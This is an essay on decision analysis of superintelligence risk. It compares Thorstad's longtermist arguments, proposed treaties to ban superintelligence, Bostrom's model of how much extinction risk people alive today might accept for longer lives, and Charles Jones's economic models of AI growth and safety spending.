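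Reducing the risk is worth far more if humanity is passing through a short period of danger, which Thorstad, following the astronomer Carl Sagan, calls the time of perils. If the risk is 20 percent per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.1 percent, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. But if the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, the same cut is worth only a tenth of a century, because humanity will probably die out before the period ends. Thorstad argues by analogy that someone with a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of a weekend should put a lot of effort into surviving it, while someone who faces that chance every day for a year might do better to enjoy the time left.

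Thorstad doubts that growing wisdom or wealth will make humanity safe soon enough, but he sets aside the possibility that AI will. That possibility matters most for a decision about superintelligence. If a successful launch would make humanity safe for good, a long future depends on getting the launch right. If it would not, both the loss from a fatal launch and the gain from a successful one are smaller. Thorstad's argument therefore gives no reason to gamble on superintelligence for the sake of future generations.

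Nobody knows the extinction risk per century, and this uncertainty makes the expected future longer. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, discusses two estimates by economists. Nicholas Stern used a risk of 0.1 percent a year, and Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this is at least ten times too high. Stern's figure gives an expected future of about 1,000 years, and a risk ten times lower gives 10,000. Someone who finds the two risks equally credible should expect 5,500 years on average, which would make a percentage point of safety worth a delay of about 55 years.

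Even a long future might contain few people. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that only twenty to thirty billion more people will ever be born if birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman. That is fewer than four for each person alive today.

In the earlier example, abstaining gives each living person 40 more years and a successful launch gives them 100. Thirty billion future people who live for 80 years each add about 300 years per living person. Abstaining is then worth 340 years, and building is worth 400 years multiplied by the chance of success. Even this fairly small number of future people lowers the highest risk worth taking to 15 percent, from 60 percent if only the living count. With a hundred future people for each living person, it falls below 1 percent. The projection may be a poor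 guide to a world with superintelligence because, as Thorstad notes, digital minds designed to expand could multiply in a way that humans probably will not.

### Do distant lives and tiny chances count in full?

Economists often discount future benefits. If the value of a life falls by 1 percent for each year it lies in the future, the whole future is worth only about 100 years at today's value. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point then justifies delaying superintelligence by about one year. At a discount rate of 0.1 percent, it justifies a delay of about ten years.

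There are good reasons to discount future money, and to allow for the chance that future people will never exist. But it is hard to defend valuing their lives less just because they come later. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, one death today matters as much as about 21,000 deaths in a thousand years. Some philosophers defend a discount by arguing that we have special obligations to people who are closer to us. This may be a reason to do more for our children than for distant descendants, but it is a weaker excuse for risking those descendants' existence.

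Another objection is that expected value gives too much weight to tiny chances of enormous gains. Someone who follows it strictly might neglect sick people today for a project that will almost certainly fail but has a minute chance of saving a vast future. Philosophers call this fanaticism. The objection is a good reason to distrust the conclusion that a year's delay is worthwhile for a one-in-a-billion reduction in risk. It is a weaker reason to reject a delay that reduces the risk by one percentage point, since patients take a chance of that size seriously when they choose between treatments.

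However, such a vast future may be very unlikely. Thorstad calculates that for humanity to have even one chance in a hundred million of lasting another billion years, the risk of extinction would have to stay below about two in a million per century for the entire time. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to assign such a future a very low probability, because we do not know how well people will prepare for the dangers. The case for caution holds even if the future lasts only 10,000 years, because cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would still be worth a century's delay.

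Rejecting the impersonal view changes the answer much more. If there is nothing good about creating happy people, it does not matter how many of them the future could contain, and Thorstad accepts that this view might hold even if that number is astronomical. In 2003 Bostrom considered the person-affecting view, on which extinction would take an average of about 40 years of life from each person now alive. He thought this was roughly as serious as ongoing tragedies such as poverty, hunger and disease. But if some people now alive could survive to enjoy much longer and better lives, the living would have a strong reason to want both speed and safety, since some of them die every day. In 2026 he worked out how much risk they should accept.

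Someone can deny that possible people have any claim on us and still think extinction is worse than the deaths of everyone alive. Extinction would also end every culture and leave unfinished the work in science and art that people expected others to continue. These losses are real, but it is hard to say how many years of delay in building superintelligence they would justify.

### The case for a ban

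In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to his 2025 book with Soares, Yudkowsky writes that both of them would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than ours. They reject the idea that we must choose between building superintelligence now and never having it. They argue that we could take the time to do it properly, and that if we rush, we will lose the benefits along with everything else.

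Yudkowsky takes seriously the objection that people are dying in the meantime, which he once made himself. He answers that superintelligence would kill the same people. He recommends faster medical research, specialized AI to help with it, and preserving the brains of the dead until medicine can revive them. He thinks this would give the sick better odds than hoping that a superintelligence likes them.

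*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the book's website, describes a possible ban. Countries would agree not to build superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how much computing it takes to produce such a system, so the limits are deliberately low. The treaty would prohibit using more than 10²⁴ computing operations in a training run, or more than 10²³ to train an existing model further. Developers would have to report runs above 10²² operations in advance. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. A new international agency could allow exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

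Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a similar agreement, led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. They note that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, had already taken about four times as much computing as the limit would allow. They would also restrict research on better training methods, because such methods would let developers make stronger AI with the same chips. The ban would last until researchers had solved alignment, or how to make an AI's goals match what people want, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues admit that the world would lose useful AI in the meantime, that the agreement could help authoritarians in some ways, and that governments do not yet have the political will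 for it.

Whether this is a good bargain for people now alive depends on how dangerous a launch would be today. If a launch had a 95 percent chance of killing everyone, it would kill 7.6 billion of the world's 8 billion people in expectation. About 1.9 billion people would die during a thirty-year ban at the present rate, but a launch would almost certainly have killed them anyway, so the ban is clearly better.

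Now suppose the chance of extinction is 10 percent. A launch kills 800 million people in expectation, and if it succeeds it might save most of the 1.9 billion. Even if thirty years of research made superintelligence perfectly safe, more people now alive would die because of the ban than because of an immediate launch. The two death tolls are equal at a risk of about 23 percent. Better medicine would reduce the deaths caused by waiting, and brain preservation could reduce them a great deal, but nobody has ever revived a preserved brain.

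Many experts give estimates below that level. Scher and colleagues cite the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent in 2023, and Amodei, who put it at 10 to 25 percent. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38 percent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10 percent or more. Someone who accepts the lower of these estimates and cares only about the living has little reason to support a thirty-year ban, but might support a shorter one.

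Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable. They note that the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. AI companies fall far short of these ordinary safety standards. But the comparison doesn't show that a 10 percent risk is always too high, because superintelligence might save billions of lives and nuclear power would not.

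Counting future generations makes the argument for a ban much stronger. If thirty years of work lowered the risk from 10 percent to 1 percent, a thirty-year delay would be worth it by Bostrom's formula as long as the future lasts more than about 330 years and the delay does not add other dangers. So a supporter of the ban needs either a very high estimate of the risk or concern for people who do not yet exist.

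The delay also has to be useful. Limits on chips and training, if countries enforced them, would address much of Yudkowsky's old worry that faster computers would make delay useless. But Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. If so, researchers may learn little about those problems from the weaker systems a ban would allow, and thirty years of work might lower the risk by much less than nine points.

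## How much risk would people alive today accept for longer and better lives?

Superintelligence might kill everyone now alive, but it might also save them from dying of old age. In February 2026 Bostrom published calculations in which launching it immediately raises their life expectancy even if the launch has a 97 percent chance of killing them all. He does not conclude that humanity should accept such a risk. He sets the impersonal view aside in the paper, and he writes in an introductory note that important factors he does not cover would also affect which launch date is best, all things considered.

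### The build-now-or-never model

The 97 percent figure comes from the simplest model in the paper, in which people must launch superintelligence either immediately or never. Bostrom supposes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (about 73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He supposes that with superintelligence, medicine could hold everyone's annual chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. At that rate, people would live for another 1 ÷ 0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400.

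Let *p* be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. People can then expect (1 − *p*) × 1,400 more years if someone launches superintelligence, and 40 if nobody does. Launching gives them more years if

*p* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97.1 percent.

If a successful launch adds only 20 years, so that people have 60 left instead of 40, the highest risk worth taking is 1 − 40/60, or 33.3 percent.

Bostrom also gives a general formula that allows for better lives as well as longer ones. Let *m*₀ be a person's yearly chance of death without superintelligence and *m*₁ the yearly chance after a successful launch. Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after, so that *q*₁ is twice *q*₀ if a year afterwards is worth two years now. When the yearly chance of death stays at *m*, people live for another 1/*m* years on average. Never launching is therefore worth *q*₀/*m*₀, and launching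 is worth (1 − *p*) × *q*₁/*m*₁. Launching is better if

*p* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀).

The table shows the highest risk worth taking for different gains. The first two rows are Bostrom's, and the third applies his formula to a launch that improves life without lengthening it.

| Average years left after a successful launch | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
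| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| 40 | 0% | 50% | 90% |

The limit depends much more on whether people would get a dramatic extension of life at all than on the exact figure of 1,400 years. Doubling that figure raises the limit by only 1.4 percentage points, and halving it lowers the limit by less than three.

### How good is the comparison with surgery?

Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery helps to explain why such a high risk could make sense. Suppose a patient will live for six months without an operation and for ten years if it succeeds. The operation raises her life expectancy at any risk of death below 95 percent, and nobody would call her reckless for accepting a risk of 30 percent. Bostrom thinks critics of AI overlook that we are all in a similar position, and he replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that everyone also dies if nobody builds superintelligence.

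In an interview described in Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*, the journalist Steven Levy objected to Bostrom that if superintelligence kills everyone, there will be no new people either. Bostrom said that he had been very concerned with that, but that the paper is about what would be best for the people who exist now.

Even for those people, the comparison with surgery is imperfect. The average person has decades to live, not months, and is more like a healthy woman in her thirties offered a treatment for ageing. If the treatment killed nine patients in ten, few doctors would offer it, however long the survivors lived. Surgeons can also estimate risk from the results of earlier operations. Nobody has ever launched a superintelligence, so estimates of the chance of disaster are much less reliable.

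A patient also decides for herself whether to have an operation, whereas launching superintelligence would put eight billion people at risk whether or not they agreed. Bostrom has replied that one can work out how a choice would affect people's interests without deciding who should make it. That is true, but the comparison with surgery then supports only a claim about what would benefit people, not a claim that anyone may make the choice for them.

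### What are the extra years worth?

The simple model treats 1,400 years as exactly 35 times as valuable as 40. Bostrom doubts that most people see it that way. Few would toss a coin if heads doubled their remaining life and tails killed them at once, though the average number of years is the same whether they toss it or not. To allow for this, he uses a function in which each extra year is worth a little less than the one before. The value of *y* years is

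*u*(*y*) = *y*^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ),

where γ measures how quickly extra years lose value. If γ is 0, every year counts equally. Bostrom mainly uses 0.26, a typical figure from research in health economics.

He applies the function in more complicated models, where people can choose when to launch, but it also works for the choice between now and never. With γ at 0.26, the value of a life is proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74. Immediate death has a value of zero. Launching is then better if

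(1 − *p*) × 1,400^0.74 > 40^0.74,

which means that

*p* < 1 − (40/1,400)^0.74 ≈ 92.8 percent.

So 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, down from 35 times, but the highest risk worth taking falls by only four percentage points. If a successful launch gives people 60 years, the limit falls from 33 to 26 percent. Bostrom also tries values of γ from 0.15 to 0.35, which would put the limit between about 95 and 90 percent in the 1,400-year case.

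This function may still overstate people's willingness to gamble. Someone with 40 years left who valued life this way would accept a 40 percent chance of dying today to have 80 years left if they survived. Few people seem likely to take that gamble. Nobody has ever had to choose between an ordinary lifespan and 1,400 years, so the research provides no direct evidence of how people would value the later centuries.

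Impatience makes a much bigger difference. Many people care less about what happens to them in the distant future, and in other models Bostrom allows for this with a discount rate, usually 3 percent a year. Adding 0.03 to both yearly death rates puts this discount into the formula. The 40 years are then worth 1/0.055, or about 18 years at today's value, and the 1,400 years are worth 1/0.0307, or about 33 years. The highest risk worth taking falls from 97 to 44 percent. Setting γ to 0.26 as well lowers it to 35 percent.

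These limits are still above Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity, but below Irving's estimate of about 50 percent. To accept the risk, someone who shares Irving's view and discounts the future at 3 percent would need superintelligence to make life better as well as longer. If life afterwards is twice as good, the limit rises again to 61 percent, or 72 percent if γ is 0.

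Other people doubt that very long lives are worth having, perhaps because they think years beyond about 70 add little. Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks it seems plausible mainly because old age now brings illness, loneliness and the loss of independence, which need not trouble someone whom medicine has made young again. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

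The study is good evidence that old and sick people want to go on living, but it also counts against assuming that superintelligence would make life several times better. Someone who would give up no more than one month in twelve for excellent health thinks a healthy year is at most 12/11, or about 1.09, times as good as a year of illness. Bostrom's table uses factors of two and ten. Superintelligence might improve life in many ways besides health, but those benefits would have to account for almost all of an improvement that large.

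### Would people get them?

Bostrom expects superintelligence to speed up medicine enormously. He imagines doctors regrowing the neurons that Alzheimer's disease destroys and curing cancer without the side effects of chemotherapy. In an interview released in November 2026, he called a life expectancy of 1,200 to 1,400 years perhaps "a quite conservative lower bound", according to IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans*. That is how long people would live on average if ageing stopped raising their chance of death. He calls it conservative because superintelligence could also prevent many accidents, infections and suicides, and because people might one day make backup copies of their minds. But the figure is conservative only if medicine can stop ageing from raising the chance of death, and IBTimes UK points out that he offers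 no clinical evidence that anyone could live so long.

Bostrom's argument does not require rejuvenation to be likely. Suppose that a launch that does not kill everyone has only a one-in-ten chance of leading to rejuvenation, and otherwise leaves people with their 40 years. Such a launch then gives people 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years on average, and the highest risk worth taking is still 77 percent. If the chance of rejuvenation is one in a hundred, the limit is 25 percent. These results depend heavily on counting each of the 1,400 years in full. If additional years count for less, with γ at 0.26, the two limits fall to 56 and 11 percent.

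A delay in developing the treatments would also barely change the average. If people had to wait 20 years after the launch, the limit would fall only from 97 to 95 percent. Yet at the present death rate, about 39 percent of the people alive at the launch would die before the treatments arrived. Bostrom argues that AI systems slightly weaker than AGI would not quickly reduce deaths, because medical innovations need long clinical trials and then more time to spread around the world. A superintelligence might find ways to shorten the process, but it would still have to learn the long-term effects of treatments on human bodies.

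The average is most misleading if only some people benefit. If a tenth of humanity receives rejuvenation and the rest gain nothing, the average benefit is the same as if everyone had a one-in-ten chance of receiving it, so the limit is again 77 percent. But at that limit, nine people in ten would face a 77 percent chance of death for no benefit, when no risk is worth taking for them. Bostrom mentions that citizens of the country that leads in AI might gain more than others, but he leaves that question out of the paper. Superintelligence could make treatment very cheap, but the people who controlled it would still have to be willing to share it.

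Those people might also use superintelligence to dominate everyone else permanently, and the rest might live for centuries in misery. The model leaves out this possibility, because in it the worst outcome is death, which has a value of zero. If a miserable life were as bad as a good life of the same length is good, each percentage point of probability that shifted from the good life to the miserable one would count twice, once for the lost benefit and once for the added harm. A 10 percent chance of this outcome would therefore lower the acceptable risk of extinction by 20 points, from 97 to 77 percent.

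People might live much longer even without superintelligence. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that ordinary medical research, perhaps with the help of weaker AI, will give people now alive the same 1,400 years. Without superintelligence, they could then expect an average of 0.3 × 1,400 + 0.7 × 40 = 448 years, and the highest risk worth taking would be 68 percent.

Bostrom agrees that an effective treatment for ageing would be a reason to delay superintelligence, perhaps for decades. He has also said that longevity medicine has progressed slowly so far. He thinks there is some chance that present methods of preserving people's brains already work, but almost nobody uses them. These are reasonable grounds for doubting that 30 percent is the right figure. But the result depends on the chance of life extension without superintelligence, which he does not estimate.

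### Killing most people to help the rest

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk of catastrophe can be understood more generally as the expected share of humanity that would die. Critics have applied this to an imagined technology that is certain to kill 97 percent of people, chosen by lot, and give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each. The average is 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years per person, which is more than the 40 they would have without it. By the standard of the simple model, using the technology would therefore be better, although it would kill about 7.8 billion people for the sake of 240 million.

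Almost everyone would find this lottery monstrous. The critics argue that a 97 percent chance of extinction is even worse, because the lottery's 240 million survivors could at least have children and rebuild. They conclude that anyone who rejects the lottery should certainly reject that risk of extinction too.

Bostrom has replied that it would be highly misleading to take his model as showing that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. The model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and it leaves out important factors such as how the benefits are distributed and whether extra years lose value. He also suggests that there may be a moral difference between setting out to kill people and allowing technological progress to continue, even if the results are the same. He adds that a lottery gives everyone the same chance but leads to very unequal outcomes, and some people object to that inequality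 in itself.

The first reply is correct, and it answers anyone who reads the 97 percent figure as a recommendation. But the more complicated models still have the problem, because they also treat an x percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of x percent of people. With a discount rate of 3 percent and γ at 0.26, the same reasoning would allow someone to kill just under 35 percent of humanity to rejuvenate the rest.

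The moral difference between killing people and allowing progress may excuse a government that fails to stop AI companies, but it does less to excuse the companies themselves. If they launch a system that they believe has a high chance of killing everyone, they are doing more than allowing something to happen. The appeal to equality also has a strange consequence, because killing the last 240 million people would make the outcome perfectly equal without making the lottery any better.

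The gamble still has some merit, because someone might willingly accept the odds for herself, and each person's odds are the same in the lottery as in the launch of superintelligence. The lottery is horrifying partly because it would mean forcing those odds on people who would refuse. But most people would not have agreed to the launch of superintelligence either.

### Caring about more than one's own life

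The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out most of what living people want. He guesses that if you asked ordinary people what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, most would not say 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent, but would think the question was mad. His guess is not based on a survey, but it is plausible, because people want their children to have good lives and many want humanity to continue after they are gone.

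Bostrom does discuss concern for relatives, but thinks its effects roughly cancel out. A grandmother might prefer a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, while a young man might prefer an earlier one for the sake of his parents. That may be right for living relatives, but as Haggstrom points out, it leaves out concern for future generations. When other readers raised the same objection, Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, and said that the wish for the world not to end belongs in the analysis of extinction that he had set aside.

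A simple change to the model shows how much this wish could matter. Suppose someone values humanity's survival after her death as much as *h* extra years of her own life, and that humanity will survive if nobody builds superintelligence. Abstaining is worth 40 + *h* years to her, and launching is worth (1 − *p*) × (1,400 + *h*) years. If she values humanity's survival as much as the 40 years she has left, she should still accept a risk of up to 94 percent. She would have to value it at more than 1,320 years to refuse a risk of 50 percent.

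But if she also discounts her own future at 3 percent a year, her remaining life has a present value of about 18 years and rejuvenation about 33. If she again values humanity's survival as much as the rest of her own life, the highest risk she would accept falls to 28 percent. Moderate impatience and moderate concern for humanity are both common, and together they rule out most of the risk that Bostrom's simple model would allow.

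Some of Bostrom's defenders doubt that people care so much about the distant future. They point out that birth rates are falling and that political debates are mostly about people alive today. Bostrom adds that governments spend much less on preventing climate change and storing nuclear waste than on services for the present population, and often leave large debts to the next one. This is good evidence that people don't value future lives as much as their own, but they could value them much less and still think it would be terrible if there were none.

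If people in 1800 could have gambled on immortality at a 90 percent risk of extinction, Bostrom's simple model would have favoured the gamble, and we would probably not exist. On the person-affecting view, this would have been no loss to us. Most of us are still glad that nobody tried, and future people may likewise be glad if we decline the gamble.

Haggstrom also accuses Bostrom of using the restriction to existing people as a "deniability clause", which lets him argue for speed and then disown the conclusion when challenged. Haggstrom thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing this analysis first and leaving future generations for later work. He also complains that the paper does not mention consent, and would want at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

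The accusation is partly fair. Bostrom states the restriction in his subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*, and writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". He has also told readers he would not defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth about morality. He thinks it may be one part of a better view, and finds it useful to examine the parts separately.

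But Bostrom does not always write so cautiously. He states without qualification that surgery is the right comparison. In one version of the paper, he writes that it is "clear" that our life expectancy is higher if someone develops superintelligence reasonably soon, but in the version he posted online he calls this "plausible". Journalists have repeated the most dramatic result. Exame's *‘Todos morrem mesmo’* (May 2026) told Brazilian readers that by the study's logic even a 96 percent chance of destroying humanity would be mathematically justifiable, though it also explained that Bostrom was considering only people alive today. Bostrom has accepted that people will probably quote his work in misleading ways, and says he is not good at staying on message.

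### Would a pause harm the living?

Some of Bostrom's defenders go further than he does and argue that pausing AI would gravely harm billions of people, because patients would die waiting for treatments that advanced AI could have developed. They say it makes no difference to a woman dying of cancer whether we call her death a harm or a failure to receive a benefit.

Their opponents reply that failing to help someone is different from harming her. A factory that gives people cancer harms them, but a scientist who retires a year before she would have found a cure does not. The defenders answer that a government that forces AI companies to pause is not like the retiring scientist. They compare it to someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head to stop him from operating, and who would be responsible for the patient's death.

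This is a good answer if the operation endangers only a consenting patient. If the surgeon's equipment might blow up the hospital, the patient may die if he is stopped, but everyone else in the building is protected. A pause on superintelligence also protects the people it deprives of treatment, so it harms them overall only if they lose more from the delay than they gain in safety. At least one defender who says a pause would harm billions of people also admits that the case for speed depends largely on the risk being low.

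## How much risk would faster economic growth justify?

Superintelligence might make people very rich as well as long-lived. In *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction faster growth would justify. He found that the answer depends mostly on how much people still gain from more money once they have plenty of it. The calculations are in his 2023 working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, which Jones says he wrote to show which assumptions matter rather than to settle whether to shut AI down.

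### When to switch off a dangerous AI

Jones imagines a planner who decides for everyone how long to run an advanced AI. In his main example, each year of running it raises consumption per person by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, a figure he made up for illustration. For comparison, American incomes have grown by about 2 percent a year for the past 150 years. When the planner switches the AI off, the growth and the danger both end, and people keep the standard of living they have reached.

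To compare money with lives, Jones uses the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. American government agencies use values of about $10 million. Jones divides this by the 40 years a 40-year-old might still live, which makes a year of life worth $250,000, or about six times what the average American consumes in a year.

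Running the AI for another year therefore costs a 1 percent chance of losing something worth six years' consumption, which is equivalent to 6 percent of consumption. The gain is 10 percent, so the planner continues. But richer people will pay more for a year of life, so the cost rises as consumption grows. If *g* is the growth rate, δ the yearly risk and *v* the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption, the planner should stop when

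δ × *v* = *g*, or *v* = *g*/δ.

In this example the planner stops when a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption. If the risk is 2 percent a year, it is equivalent to losing 12 percent of consumption from the start, so the planner never switches the AI on. The planner would start it only if the yearly risk were no higher than 10/6 percent, or about 1.7 percent.

The planner also refuses a 1 percent risk if the AI raises consumption by only 5 percent a year. This matters because 10 percent growth is an optimistic assumption. In slides for a 2025 talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones notes that 150 years of automation have not made the American economy grow faster, and he thinks AI might only keep growth at 2 percent for a while longer.

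### How quickly does extra money lose its value?

Most people would gain more from their first $10,000 a year than from an extra $10,000 on top of a million. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, where utility is a measure of how good someone's life is. Jones uses a standard function in which γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value, much as Bostrom's γ does for extra years of life. If consumption is *c*, utility is

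*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ),

or *ū* + ln *c* if γ is 1. Death has a utility of zero, and Jones chooses the constant *ū* so that a year of life today is worth six times yearly consumption.

When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. Setting today's average American consumption at 1 gives the following utilities.

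| Consumption | Logarithmic utility, 6 + ln *c* | Utility with γ = 2, 7 − 1/*c* |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 6 | 6 |
| Twice as high | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Ten times as high | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| 55 times as high | 10 | 6.98 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 7 |

The value of a year of life, *v*, is *u*(*c*) divided by *c* times marginal utility, the utility that a small amount of extra consumption adds per unit. With logarithmic utility, *v* = 6 + ln *c*. It reaches 10 when ln *c* is 4, which means that people consume about 55 times as much as today. At 10 percent a year this takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is

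1 − *e*^(−0.01 × 40) ≈ 33 percent.

If γ is 2, *v* = 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when *c* is 11/7, or about 1.57. The planner stops after 4.5 years, when people are 57 percent richer, and accepts a total risk of about 4 percent. If γ is 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years and accepts a total risk of about 2 percent.

Logarithmic utility also has an odd consequence if the AI is safer. At a yearly risk of 0.5 percent, the planner would run it for 140 years, accepting a total extinction risk of 50 percent to make people more than a million times richer. With γ at 2, the planner would run the same AI for 11 years at a total risk of about 5 percent, and the total would not rise much above that at any yearly risk, however small. The choices with γ at 2 are easier to believe, because it is hard to see how the last few doublings could be worth risking everyone's life.

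When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling. In the table, the average American already has 6 of a possible 7 units, so unlimited consumption would add only one. If the alternative were to stay at today's standard of living forever, the highest risk worth taking for unlimited consumption would be 1 − 6/7, or about 14 percent. But ordinary growth will supply much of that last unit anyway. Jones allows for this in a second model, where the economy grows by 2 percent a year without AI. The highest risk worth taking then falls to 7 percent.

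When γ is 1 or less, there is no ceiling, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction for unlimited consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that many economists prefer values of γ above 1.

Jones's choice of Americans also makes the planner cautious, because poorer people have more to gain. If γ is 2 and the yearly risk is 2 percent, the average American would never run the AI, but someone who consumes half as much should want to run it for more than five years, at a total risk of about 10 percent. No single value of γ represents everyone the decision affects, either. In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones says that the entrepreneurs who design AI may be more tolerant of risk than the average person.

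### Why longer lives justify more risk

In Jones's second model, the planner decides only whether to launch an AI that may kill everyone at once. The table gives the highest risk worth taking. In the last column, the AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10 percent growth | Unlimited consumption | 10 percent growth and half the death rate |
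|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In Jones's 2025 slides, the limit for growth alone is 2 percent or less whether γ is 2 or 3. For γ of 2, that is somewhat lower than the limit in the working paper.

When γ is 2 or 3, halving the death rate justifies far more risk than unlimited wealth does. A person's 200th year of life can be as good as her 50th, but her 200th million dollars is worth almost nothing to her. A lower death rate can also be weighed directly against a risk of extinction, because both change a person's chance of being alive.

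A short calculation gives most of the result. The planner discounts the future by 1 percent a year after allowing for births, and 1 percent of people die each year. The future is then worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50 years at today's value. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/(0.01 + 0.005), or about 67 years. The highest risk worth taking to halve the death rate is therefore 1 − 50/67, or about 25 percent, even if nobody gets any richer.

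Bostrom used the same reasoning to reach a limit of 97 percent. Jones's limit is much lower because he assumes a smaller gain in life expectancy and discounts the future. Both models therefore support the conclusion that someone who thinks the risk is 10 or 20 percent can justify a launch by its effect on lifespans but probably not by its effect on incomes.

Jones's planner counts future people, but at a discount. A lower discount rate gives them more weight, which reduces the acceptable risk if AI only makes people richer. With γ at 2 and unlimited consumption, the highest acceptable risk falls from 7 to 3 percent. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change in the discount rate raises it from 30 to 91 percent.

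This seems to contradict the earlier finding that concern for future generations should make people cautious. The results differ because Jones assumes AI would lengthen every future life as well as the lives of people alive now. He also holds the birth rate constant, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever, and the planner counts the extra people as a benefit. In a simpler example, he fixes the number of births and gives each year of life equal weight. Doubling everyone's lifespan then doubles the total value of the future, which justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

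Future generations would gain this much only if people never learned to lengthen life without the AI. If they learned to after a century or two, declining the gamble would deprive the people who lived before then of many years of life, but later generations would lose nothing. Someone who cared about the whole future would then have a strong reason to wait. The 91 percent figure also depends heavily on the discount rate. Jones chose one at which the planner hardly discounts the future if the AI succeeds, which makes success worth 2,000 years at today's value, compared with 182 years without the AI.

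### How much should people pay for safety?

The first two models take the risk as given but let people spend money to reduce it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will be built and estimates how much to spend. He begins with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. Jones admits that there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount.

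The value of a statistical life is a better starting point. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over 20 years, this is about 5 percent of GDP a year. But this is the value of removing the whole risk, and nobody knows how much of it the money would remove.

Jones's main case therefore has the following inputs.

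- AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone ten years from now if nobody spends anything on safety.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, or a quarter of a percentage point.
- An average American's remaining life is worth $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption.
- γ is 2, and future generations count for nothing.

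Jones calculates that people should spend 15.8 percent of GDP on safety every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. If they also cared about one future generation as large as the present population, they should spend 29.5 percent. Because the inputs are uncertain, he ran ten million simulations with different values. The average result was 8.1 percent of GDP, but in a third of the simulations the best choice was to spend nothing, usually because the risk was low or money did little to reduce it. The version published as a book chapter again concludes that at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios.

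The estimate of 15.8 percent looks much too high given the inputs. Spending that share for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American and reduce risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model appears to measure the value of life in years of consumption but to count ten years of spending as a sacrifice of only one year's consumption.

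If costs and benefits are put in the same units, the best amount to spend in the main case is zero, because the first $1,000 per person would buy a reduction in risk worth only about $400. If the risk were 10 percent instead of 1 percent, with the other inputs unchanged, the best amount to spend would be 15.8 percent. A 10 percent risk is at the bottom of the ranges that Hinton and Amodei have given, so people who share their views could still defend very large spending.

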